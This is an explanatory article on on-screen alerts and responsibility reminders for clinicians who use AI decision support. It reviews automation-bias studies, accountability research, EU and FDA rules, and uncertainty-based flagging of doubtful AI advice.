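# Alerts and responsibility reminders for clinicians who use AI advice

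## What the prompts are and how their effect is measured

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians advice about a particular patient, such as a likely diagnosis, a risk score or a warning about a prescription. Older systems follow fixed rules. Newer ones use machine learning, and the most recent use large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT, which can read a clinician's free-text notes and reply with a diagnosis and reasons for it. All of these systems make mistakes. In most clinics that use them, a human still makes the decision and is supposed to catch the mistakes. European law also relies on human oversight. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) describes the EU's AI Act as barring AI from working autonomously in high-risk fields such as health care and requiring people to approve or reject its output.

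Clinicians do not always catch mistakes in AI advice, and designers have tried to help them with on-screen messages. Some are alerts that mark a case as dangerous or a piece of advice as doubtful. Others remind clinicians that they are responsible for the decision. Whether either kind works depends a good deal on when the message appears and how success is defined.

### Where a prompt can enter a case

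A designer could show a clinician a message at several points in a consultation that involves AI advice. In an invented case, a 58-year-old woman comes to a clinic with a hot, swollen calf ten days after a knee operation. The clinician examines her and enters a provisional diagnosis of deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg. The AI system processes the same notes and instead suggests cellulitis, a skin infection, to be treated with antibiotics. The clinician weighs the two diagnoses, chooses one and signs the record, and the patient leaves with either a prescription or a referral for a scan.

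| Prompt | What it is | Usual moment | How it might read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-risk alert | A notice that this patient is likely to come to harm, or that an error here would be costly | Before the case, or as the notes go in | "Swollen leg after recent surgery: high risk of a clot. A missed clot can be fatal." |
| Reliability flag | A notice that the AI's advice on this case is more likely than usual to be wrong | With the advice | "Low reliability: this system makes more errors in patients with recent surgery." |
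| Disagreement prompt | A message that appears when the clinician's own judgment and the AI's advice differ | Once both are on record | "You entered deep vein thrombosis. The system suggests cellulitis. Check the findings again before you confirm." |
| Responsibility reminder | A message, signature or required justification that tells clinicians the decision is theirs to answer for | Before the first case, or at sign-off | "You are responsible for this diagnosis. Sign to confirm that you have reviewed the AI's advice." |

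A case-risk alert concerns the patient. It applies whether or not the AI's suggestion is good, and a hospital could issue it without any AI advice. A reliability flag concerns the advice, and it must vary from case to case to be useful. The standard notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is not a reliability flag because it accompanies right and wrong answers alike. It may make readers warier in general, but it does not help them tell which answers to distrust. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists an experiment on this notice, in which Kıyak and colleagues compared medical students who saw it with students who did not. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 physicians, used a reliability flag that paired an accuracy rating with traffic-light colours.

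A disagreement prompt compares the AI's advice with the clinician's own judgment, so the clinician must record that judgment before the advice appears. In *Nothing works without the doctor*, an interview study of physicians who tried a decision-support system, some took the recommendation as their starting point, while a large proportion preferred to finish their own assessment and then use the recommendation to question it. The prompt will seldom appear for clinicians who start from the recommendation, because the advice will already have shaped their judgment.

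Responsibility reminders can appear at almost any point. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) placed them at two points in a vignette study, in which 96 licensed physicians decided on written cases with no real patients. Each physician first acknowledged a statement about who answers for the diagnosis. For each of ten cases, the physician then entered a diagnosis and a confidence rating, saw a diagnosis with reasons from the model GPT-5.2, and marked whether they agreed with it. If the two diagnoses matched, the next case began. If they differed, the physician chose whether to revise. A second message about responsibility appeared before the final answer. In one group, the researchers tied this message to the moment of disagreement, so it served as both a disagreement prompt and a responsibility reminder. The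 four categories can therefore overlap, and a result for one product may not carry over to another with the same name.

Any of the four can also be interruptive or passive. An interruptive alert blocks the work until the clinician answers or dismisses it, whereas the clinician can ignore a passive one. Penda Health, a network of primary-care clinics in Nairobi, uses both kinds in AI Consult, an LLM tool that checks clinicians' records for errors during the visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes three colours of output. Green is a tick that means no concerns. Yellow is a ringing bell that clinicians may open or leave alone. Red is a pop-up that clinicians must view and acknowledge before they can go on, and Penda reserves it for problems where harm is likely or severe. A red alert about an unnecessary antibiotic is hard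 to place in the table above, because it warns of a serious error, as a case-risk alert does, but also shows that the model disagrees with the clinician.

Penda's engineers found that timing mattered as much as colour. They first considered running the check only when a patient was about to move to the pharmacy or the laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the next steps to the patient and found it uncomfortable to take them back. Penda moved the check earlier, to when a clinician finishes an important field of the record and clicks elsewhere. In one test version, acknowledging a red alert counted as finishing a field, which set off another check and sometimes another red alert, in a loop. Red alerts also fired too often for gaps in the patient's history, so Penda loosened the severity threshold, because clinicians who see too many alerts begin to ignore them (alert fatigue).

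### Following wrong advice, and missing what the AI missed

All these prompts address automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking or to miss what the system did not point out. The term comes from research on aircraft cockpits. These two errors call for different remedies.

An error of commission happens when the system gives wrong advice and the clinician acts on it. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on LLMs in infectious-disease medicine, recounts a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and some patients got drugs they did not need. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions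 were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. A system in clinical use would be wrong far less often, so these figures measure how susceptible readers are rather than how often they err in practice.

An error of omission happens when the system fails to flag a problem and the clinician misses it too. Sánchez also reports an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. On cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median sensitivity, the share of cancers that they found, was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The size of the drop is uncertain because the study was small and its organisers had deliberately included many errors in the test set. The distinction matters for prompt design because a reliability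 flag is attached to a piece of advice, and in an omission there is often no advice to attach it to. A case-risk alert could still fire, because it depends on the patient.

The best-known estimate of the first error with LLMs comes from *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Its 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included practice in judging a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations for each. Half of the physicians were offered unaltered recommendations, while the other half were offered recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the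 diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

Mean accuracy was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Accuracy for the physician's top diagnosis alone was 90.5% with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

The 14-point gap is an average across all cases, but only half of them contained the errors. If the other half were unaffected, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. The researchers offered AI advice to both groups and included no third group without that offer, so the gap combines the harm of bad advice with the lost benefit of good advice, and the trial cannot separate them. The trial also included no physicians without the course. As Sánchez points out, it shows that training failed to prevent the effect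 in this group, but not whether training reduced it.

Vinas and colleagues tested whether experience alone teaches clinicians to notice when a system is wrong, in two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented rare disease. An AI had labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whichever label they had, so the drug's true effect was 50 percentage points.

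The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They later rated its effectiveness, on a scale from 0 to 100, at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received the drug, so it had no effect. These physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively.

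Part of the explanation is that the physicians' own choices produced misleading evidence for the label. At the dosing rates of the first experiment, an average physician would have seen about 19 recoveries among the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and about 14 among the rest, only because fewer of the rest got the drug. About three "highly sensitive" patients went untreated, too few for a useful comparison. In the second experiment, total recoveries were the same in both groups, but the physician would have seen about 16 patients recover after taking the drug in one group and 8 in the other. Consistent with this, physicians who gave more doses to the "low sensitivity" patients also rated the drug as more effective for them.

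Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been sensible, much as doctors defer to guidelines, because the disease was unknown and the physicians weren't told whether anyone had validated the AI. This is a better defense of the treatment choices than of the ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing 60 outcomes. The experiments also left out the history and other details that a real clinician relies on. But the physicians saw outcomes immediately, while in practice outcomes usually arrive late or not at all.

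### Opening, acknowledging, accepting, being right

Hospitals and vendors often report that clinicians "engage" with an alert or an AI tool. The word can refer to at least five different things, and a high figure for one is weak evidence of a high figure for another.

Opening the advice is the weakest sense of using it. In the trial of 44 AI-trained physicians, about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, whether its advice was sound or flawed, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician. That figure measures interest in the tool.

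When a pop-up blocks the screen until someone clicks, nearly everyone clicks. The acknowledgment rate therefore reflects the software's design and cannot show whether anyone read the message.

Accepting the advice means changing or confirming a decision in line with it. Clinicians may read good advice without acting on it. Before the present AI Consult, Penda ran a version that clinicians had to open with a button, and they used it in about 60% of visits. Penda's quality team audited 100 of its cases, gave 85 of the outputs one of the top two ratings on a five-point scale, and found none unsafe. Yet Korom and colleagues report that the team's notes contained many cases in which clinicians did not act on correct, usable feedback. A live trial of a different tool suggests the same. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, the researchers trained a classifier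 to distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who did not, and it did no better than chance. They took this as strong evidence that physicians had not simply adopted the chatbot's text. It is weaker evidence about individual decisions, since an AI can change one diagnosis without making the notes as a whole detectably different.

Deciding correctly is a further step, and it requires somebody to establish what the correct decision was. In the study of AI Consult, which covered 39,849 visits, independent physicians reviewed visit records, and they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. (Several of the study's authors work for OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, and others for Penda.)

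The last sense is the one that patients care about. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Because so few patients in either group reported no improvement, the calls were unlikely to detect a modest benefit. The tool was followed by fewer errors in the written records, but its effect on health remains unknown.

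### Adoption of correct advice and resistance to incorrect advice

The acceptance rate is the easiest of these measures to collect, but it is also the easiest to misread. Suppose a hospital's clinicians used to accept 60% of the AI's recommendations and now accept 80%. Patients benefited if the additional acceptances replaced wrong diagnoses with right ones, but the same rise would be a cause for concern if clinicians had merely stopped checking. Overrides, in which a clinician dismisses an alert or rejects a recommendation, are ambiguous in the same way.

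Clinicians may accept too little AI advice. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 on its own scored 92%. Nobody measured why the physicians gained so little, but one of Goh and colleagues' explanations is that the physicians dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

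Researchers use two separate measures of how clinicians respond to AI advice. Adoption of correct advice is the share of cases in which clinicians switch to the AI's answer, out of those where their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. Resistance to incorrect advice is the share in which they keep their first answer, out of those where it was right and the AI's was wrong. An ideal user would score 100% on both. Someone who always follows the advice scores 100% on adoption and zero on resistance, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse. Both measures exclude cases in which the clinician's first answer and the AI's advice were both right or both wrong.

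In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (August 2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each, for 736 decisions in all. Each physician answered alone, then saw the answer from CORA, an LLM system that retrieves and cites passages from guidelines and textbooks. The physician judged whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

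In 171 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right. The physician switched in 110 of these, so adoption was 64.3%. In another 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physician kept the original answer in 31 of these, so resistance was 64.6%. With so few decisions, the confidence interval for resistance is wide, from 51.0% to 78.4%.

Whether physicians benefit from following AI advice depends heavily on the quality of the AI. If they had accepted every one of CORA's answers, they would have been right in 171 of the contested decisions and wrong in 48, and their overall accuracy would have been about 87.5%, higher than it actually was. If CORA had instead been wrong in 171 and right in 48, accepting every answer would have sharply lowered their accuracy. Clinicians rarely know which of these situations they are in, and a system that does well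 on one group of patients may do badly on another.

The same arithmetic applies to prompts. A message that makes clinicians more suspicious of all advice should raise resistance and lower adoption. If a message raised resistance in this study by 20 points and cut adoption by 10, it would preserve about 10 right answers but lose about 17 corrections, for a net loss of 7. A report that gave only the resistance figure would make the message look like a success. This count treats every error as equally harmful, though a hospital might reasonably consider some errors worse than others. To help clinicians discriminate, a prompt has to raise one rate without cancelling the gain by lowering the other.

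In the CORA study, physicians followed advice more often when they judged that at least one citation supported it, whether the advice was right or wrong. They adopted correct advice in 76.9% of cases when they saw support and in 34.0% when they did not. They resisted incorrect advice in 92.0% of cases when they saw no support, but in only 34.8% when they did, giving up their own right answer in 15 of 23 decisions. Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random. The physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already leaned towards that answer may have rated its sources more generously. It is therefore unclear how much of this large association the citations caused.

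Some studies also measure confidence calibration, which is how closely a clinician's stated confidence matches how often the clinician is right. Liu and Wu asked for confidence on a scale from 1 to 7, converted it to a scale from 0 to 1, and took the absolute gap between that and accuracy, so a lower score is better. A physician who averages 0.8 in confidence and gets 60% of cases right has a gap of 0.2. Such overconfidence matters because a clinician who feels sure has little reason to order another test or ask a colleague. However, a small gap doesn't guarantee good judgment. A physician who is 60% confident about every case and right in 60% of them has a gap of zero, but can't use that confidence to tell which cases to recheck.

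## The case for reminding clinicians that they are responsible

A clinician who examines a swollen calf alone knows that nobody else will catch a missed clot. When software also offers a diagnosis, the clinician may feel only partly responsible for the answer. People tend to put less work into a result when they feel less responsible for it. If this is why clinicians follow bad advice, reminding them that they are responsible should get them checking again.

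Reminders are also easy to add, and they don't require anyone to predict which pieces of advice are wrong. They might reduce errors of omission too, because a clinician who feels responsible for the whole patient has a reason to look beyond what the system marked.

### Why people check less when a machine advises

When several people share a task, each tends to feel less responsible for it and to leave some of the work to the others. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to AI advice. People who share a decision with an AI system feel less responsible for it and put less mental effort into it. They then follow the recommendation instead of examining the evidence properly, so any error in the recommendation passes into the decision. Feeling more responsible should reverse this process, because it gives people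 a motive to examine the evidence themselves.

Laboratory evidence supports the claim that people check less. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates flew a simple simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map for events that needed a response. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The researchers told this group that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and map were always accurate.

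The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for participants without it. The aid also gave six recommendations that the gauges or the map contradicted, and participants followed an average of 3.92 of them. They made these errors even though they underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% on average when it was 94%. The aid still helped overall, as participants who used it responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it.

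The experiment doesn't establish why people checked less. Skitka's working assumption is that operators hand over responsibility to the automation. Participants might also have checked less to save attention, which is reasonable when an aid is usually right. A reminder of responsibility should work better against the first cause than against the second.

### When accountability improves thinking

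Kupfer and colleagues distinguish responsibility, the duty to carry out a task, from accountability, the obligation to explain and justify a decision to somebody. A reminder is about responsibility, but most of the psychological evidence for reminders comes from experiments on accountability, in which people expect to defend their views to an audience.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock attributes the effects of accountability to people's wish to save effort. People who know what their audience thinks find it easiest to agree, and those who have already committed themselves to a view find it easiest to collect arguments for it. People who don't know the audience's views and haven't yet committed themselves have to anticipate objections and look for weak points in their own reasoning, which Tetlock calls pre-emptive self-criticism.

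In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the experiments and set out the conditions under which accountability makes people think more carefully. People need to learn that they are accountable before they form an opinion. They should expect questions about how they reached the decision, not only about how it turned out. The audience should be well informed, interested in accuracy and entitled to ask, and people should not know its views. Tetlock added in an interview with Government Executive (2017) that people must respect the audience, and said that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice".

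A typical one-line reminder, such as "You are responsible for this diagnosis", meets few of these conditions.

| Condition | Why it should help | Does a one-line reminder meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| People know before they decide | Someone who has already chosen tends to defend the choice | Yes if it appears before the case, no if it appears at sign-off |
| They answer for the process | They can improve how they reason, while luck affects how a case turns out | Usually not, because it mentions only the diagnosis |
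| They don't know the audience's views | They can't simply agree, so they have to anticipate objections | Doubtful, because it names no audience and clinicians may guess what the hospital wants |
| They respect the audience and accept its right to ask | They take the expected questions seriously | No, because nobody has promised to ask any |

A hospital could meet more of the conditions by instead telling clinicians in the morning, for example, that a respected senior colleague will pick two of the day's cases and ask how they weighed the findings against the AI's advice. But the colleague would then have to hold those discussions, so the measure would no longer be nearly free.

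Lerner and Tetlock also say that accountability can correct only some kinds of error. It helps when people make mistakes because they didn't pay careful attention, and already know enough to do better. If a clinician can't tell a clot from an infection on the available findings, trying harder won't supply the missing knowledge.

### Telling people, questioning them and fining them

The experiments outside medicine used quite different treatments, and only some of them resemble a reminder on a screen.

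*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports the most favourable result. Before a flight simulation began, the researchers told participants that they would be accountable for particular aspects of their work, which satisfied the condition about timing. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Kupfer and colleagues summarise the result as deeper processing of information, more checking of the automated aid and better decisions. However, the researchers were close at hand in the laboratory, whereas a clinician who dismisses a pop-up has no one watching.

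Kupfer and colleagues also describe a related experiment from the same group, with less encouraging results for short messages. Participants who received an explanation of automation bias and encouragement to verify the system's output did better than a control group, and also better than participants who received only a prompt to verify. Two-person crews were just as prone to automation bias as people working alone.

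Kupfer and colleagues came closer to testing a reminder. They asked 93 people, most of them psychology students, to act as personnel managers and pick the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard showed ratings of the applicants that supposedly came from an AI. For each job, the researchers planted three errors, overrating two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrating one whose academic title the system had failed to recognise. Participants could find the errors only by opening the second level of the dashboard, which showed each applicant's background. They had at most ten minutes per job.

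All three groups read a basic description of the dashboard. One group also read a warning that similar systems had made errors and an instruction to check all the relevant information before deciding. Another also read that European data-protection law gives applicants a right not to be subject to a purely automated decision. Participants in this group read that they were obliged to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

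For the first job, participants who had read the warning about errors opened an average of 15.2 detailed second-level pages, compared with 8.3 in the control group. The responsibility group opened 10.5, which was not reliably different from the control group. None of the groups chose better applicants than the others. For the first job, they averaged 4.39 correct choices out of five with the error warning, 4.16 with the responsibility text and 4.10 with the basic description. For the second job, the control group had the highest average.

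This result counts against reminders, but not heavily. Each group had about 30 people, and the confidence interval for the difference in page visits ran from about 4 fewer to 8 more in the responsibility group than in the control group, so the study could have missed a useful increase. The task was also easy enough to leave little room for better choices. But the responsibility text was far stronger than a typical reminder, since it cited a legal duty and told participants they would be asked about their reasoning. If that text has only a small effect, a single line is unlikely to have a large one.

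Kupfer and colleagues suggest that their text may have failed because it made people responsible for the outcome, whereas earlier research had found benefits from responsibility for the process. This explanation is only partly convincing, because participants expected questions about their reasoning, which is part of the process. The text may have failed because it lacked an audience, as the instructions didn't say who would ask the questions or judge the answers.

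The text did affect how people described themselves. On a five-point scale, the responsibility group agreed more strongly than the control group (3.5 against 2.6) that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible under data-protection law. The logs recorded no matching increase in checking. The answers are hard to interpret because the question combined a feeling, a law and a behaviour, and only one group had just read about the law. Still, they are a reason to be cautious about hospital surveys in which clinicians report that a reminder made them more careful.

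In this experiment, participants who opened more of the detailed pages picked more of the right applicants, with correlations of 0.49 for the first job and 0.34 for the second. Yet the error warning increased checking without improving the choices. This may be partly because, for the second job, the reliable increase was in checking transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot, which could not reveal the planted errors.

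Money is another way to make a decision matter to the person making it. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer and kept or changed their own. Each worker judged 24 reviews, and the AI was wrong about half of them. On eight reviews, workers earned a 50-cent bonus for every correct answer. On another eight, they also lost 80 cents for every wrong answer, so guessing would lose them 15 cents a review on average. On the remaining eight, they had to answer correctly within 30 seconds to earn the bonus.

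Haduong and Smith expected the threat of losing money to improve people's use of the advice. People facing the penalty took 40% longer over their first answer and 10% longer over the AI's advice, but their accuracy barely changed. When the AI gave no explanation, the penalty reduced resistance to incorrect advice by 6%. When a chatbot supplied a written explanation, it reduced resistance by 8% and adoption of correct advice by 5%. When the explanation instead highlighted influential words in the review, adoption rose under the penalty and resistance held steady. Overall, Haduong and Smith found no consistent benefit from the penalty.

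An effect of accountability would have been hard to find in the hotel task. People can identify fake reviews only about 55% of the time, little better than chance, so the workers had almost nothing to check the AI's answer against. Lerner and Tetlock would expect accountability to fail in this situation.

In a smaller study, participants had a task they could learn, but raising the stakes still didn't help. Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, taught 52 online participants to diagnose an invented bone disease in cartoon-like creatures. Each diagnosed 40 images without help and then the same 40 with an AI that was wrong on 12. One group read that the disease was mild and stood to lose part of a £1.50 bonus for poor accuracy. The other read that it was life-threatening, saw a warning on the screen and stood to lose £4.50, with a stricter accuracy target. (Everyone received £4.50 in the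 end.)

The high-stakes group spent longer on each AI-assisted diagnosis but was no more accurate. On images where the AI was wrong, this group gave more wrong diagnoses than the low-stakes group. Median resistance to incorrect advice was 33% under high stakes and 42% under low stakes, but this difference was just short of statistical significance.

In the low-stakes group, people who took more time were more likely to keep a correct answer when the advice was wrong. Johnson describes people under high stakes as deferring more the longer they took, but the statistical model's coefficients suggest only that extra time no longer made much difference. The study did not assign people to think for longer, and difficult images may have taken more time. The stakes manipulation may also have been weak, since the median participant in both groups gave the diagnosis the highest possible importance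 rating.

Johnson suggests that people who feel pressure and can't verify their own judgment may turn to the AI to share the responsibility. If so, a reminder could push an unsure clinician towards the advice it was meant to make them question. However, both money experiments are poor models of a reminder, because participants were penalized for bad outcomes and didn't have to explain how they had reached a decision.

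### What European and American rules expect

Rule-makers make a similar argument when they put a human in charge of an AI system. They worry that the human's approval will become a formality. Kupfer and colleagues argue that European data-protection law already requires more than passive approval, because a person who accepts every recommendation without reviewing it leaves the decision to the AI system.

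Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is less specific than Vinas and colleagues' summary of the Act suggests. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

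Article 14 does not require a message about responsibility, a signature or a written justification, though a manufacturer could include such a message among its oversight measures. The article's provision on automation bias is closer to the error warning in Kupfer and colleagues' experiment than to their responsibility text, since it concerns the danger of trusting the system too much and does not address who will be held responsible for the result.

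These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the EU had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including AI-based medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers the clinician's judgment when it decides which software to regulate as a medical device. Federal law exempts some decision-support software if it meets several conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software for a diagnosis or treatment decision. Software that analyses medical images isn't exempt.

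The FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support in January 2026. It advises developers on how to make independent review possible, for instance by explaining in plain language what the software is for, what patient information it uses and how it arrives at its recommendations. This criterion applies to the software and its labelling. The guidance doesn't require clinicians to carry out a review in each case, or developers to display a reminder of responsibility.

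Both sets of rules therefore concentrate on giving clinicians the means to check advice. A reminder can only motivate them to check it. That might help a clinician who already has an understandable explanation, the relevant findings and a few spare minutes. Without these, a reminder would make the clinician responsible for an error they had little chance of finding.

### From students and online workers to physicians

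Physicians differ from the people in these experiments in ways that could make reminders more or less effective. Their knowledge should make reminders more effective, because a physician who reconsiders a swollen leg can examine it again, ask about recent surgery or order a scan, while a worker who rereads a hotel review learns very little. Haduong and Smith also expect experts to behave differently, because expertise changes how people search for information and protects them somewhat against stress.

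But physicians already have a strong sense of responsibility. They answer to patients and colleagues and, through malpractice law, to courts. Kupfer and colleagues report that Skitka's group found responsibility hard to manipulate even among students, because people in an experiment already expect to be evaluated. Reminding physicians that they are responsible may therefore add little.

Working conditions differ as well. Kupfer and colleagues' students had only two tasks and read their instructions once. Automation bias is most common when people have a heavy workload and several jobs at once, as they do in many clinics. There might be more carelessness for a reminder to correct in such clinics, but clinicians would also have less time to act on it.

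Studies of other professionals suggest that laboratory results don't fully carry over to professional work. *Do the Right Thing* reports a simulated meeting with staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability could lead them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they answered to instead of the most accurate information. Clinicians at a hospital that has just paid for an AI system may believe that managers want them to follow it. Accountability to those managers could then make them more likely to accept its advice, right or wrong. Haduong and Smith also cite a survey of business managers by Gazit and colleagues, in which the pressure of responsibility was associated with poorer use of AI advice.

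Professional pilots offer a closer comparison, since they are highly trained and already accountable for other people's lives. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* describes parallel experiments with students and commercial pilots, which researchers ran because nobody had established whether accountability also helped with tasks of this kind. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues report in *Automation Bias* that making pilots accountable did not significantly affect their performance in simulated flights.

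Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. Mosier and colleagues found this by looking back through the data, and they had not assigned pilots to feel accountable. Careful pilots may both check their instruments and describe themselves as accountable. Even if feeling accountable did lead pilots to check more, the experimenters' attempt to make them accountable had not reliably improved their performance. A hospital that relies on reminding physicians of their responsibility would be attempting much the same thing, usually by weaker means. Liu and Wu's vignette study tests responsibility statements on physicians directly, and some American clinics have gone further by requiring prescribers to justify certain antibiotics in writing.

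## The case for flagging only the cases that need attention

A reminder of responsibility is meant to prompt the same extra care with every patient. Suppose a clinician sees 40 patients in a day and has 20 spare minutes for double-checking. Divided evenly, that is 30 seconds per patient, too little to re-examine a leg or read through an old record. If software flags four patients, the clinician can spend five minutes on each. The argument for flags is that this will usually prevent more harm, as long as the software flags the right four.

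Clinicians already ration their attention, so a flag has to improve on their own choices. In *A check for rational inattention*, Howard (2021) used millions of online chess moves to study how well people do this. Thinking longer improves the current move but leaves less time for later ones, so an ideal player would stop when more thought would hurt later moves more than it helped the current one. Howard found no clear sign that skilled players departed from this ideal. Weaker players did not adjust enough when they had little time, and a simple intervention improved how players allocated their attention. If experienced clinicians resemble the skilled players, a flag will help them mainly by giving them information they lack, such as how often the AI fails with patients like the one they are treating.

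In the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Alex Moehring, who studies how people work with AI, takes the argument further and suggests automating decisions where the AI's confidence is high and moving human attention to the harder cases. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes such a system, which grades liver scarring and selects the scans that need a radiologist. The system cut the number of radiologist assessments by 73.7% to 92.0%. Flagging applies the same idea more cautiously, because the clinician still decides every case.

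### How software picks the cases

The simplest flags come from a risk score. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, trained a model on emergency-department records from two American hospitals. The model uses a patient's age, vital signs, main complaint and past visits to estimate the probability that the patient will die during the visit or enter intensive care within 24 hours. About 6% of the patients had one of these outcomes.

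A probability becomes an alert only when someone chooses a threshold. In an invented example, 60 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate. A low threshold might flag 48 of those 60 (80%) and 188 of the other 940 (20%). Only 20% of the 236 flags would be correct, a share called the positive predictive value. A higher threshold might flag 30 of the 60 (50%) and 47 of the others (5%). That would reduce the number of flags to 77 and raise the positive predictive value to 39%, but 30 deteriorating patients would go unflagged instead of 12. Because the problem is rare, even a good risk score produces many false flags.

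A risk score of this kind produces case-risk alerts. A reliability flag needs an estimate of how likely the AI's advice is to be wrong, and the obvious starting point is the model's own uncertainty. A model that gives cellulitis a probability of 0.55 and a clot 0.40 is less certain than one that gives them 0.97 and 0.02. These probabilities are useful only if they match how often the model is right, so that about 90% of the diagnoses given a probability of 0.9 are correct.

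A good measure of uncertainty can greatly reduce the number of cases that experts need to review. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) describes an algorithm that passes uncertain cases to a human expert. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), it deferred 36% of patients. A version without uncertainty information had to defer 69% to reach the same F1 score, which combines the share of true cases found with the positive predictive value. The comparison used existing datasets, so it did not test how well experts would handle the deferred cases.

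A model can also be confidently wrong, particularly about patients unlike those in its training data. Developers can check for this by measuring how much a new patient's record differs from the training records. If few patients in the training data had recently had surgery, the patient whose calf swelled ten days after a knee operation would be flagged as unusual, even if the model gave cellulitis a probability of 0.97. However, this method also flags unusual patients whom the model diagnoses correctly, and it misses typical patients whom the model misdiagnoses.

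Developers can also train several models, perhaps five, on different samples of the same records and flag the cases on which the models disagree. With an LLM, they can ask the same question several times and compare the answers. Brown and colleagues reduced the computation needed by using a virtual ensemble, which treats partial versions of one model as if they were separate models. All these comparisons miss errors that the models share, which are likely when the models learned from the same records.

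Brown and colleagues then divided the uncertainty scores into high and low groups of roughly equal size. That threshold is convenient but arbitrary, since it labels about half of the training cases as doubtful whether the model gets 2% or 20% of them wrong.

Brown and colleagues also trained second models, called auditors, to predict the first model's errors. The simplest auditor uses the first model's probability, its uncertainty and the clinician's own decision to estimate whether the prediction is wrong. It learns from errors on records that the first model has already seen. They acknowledge that such an auditor may work less well on new patients.

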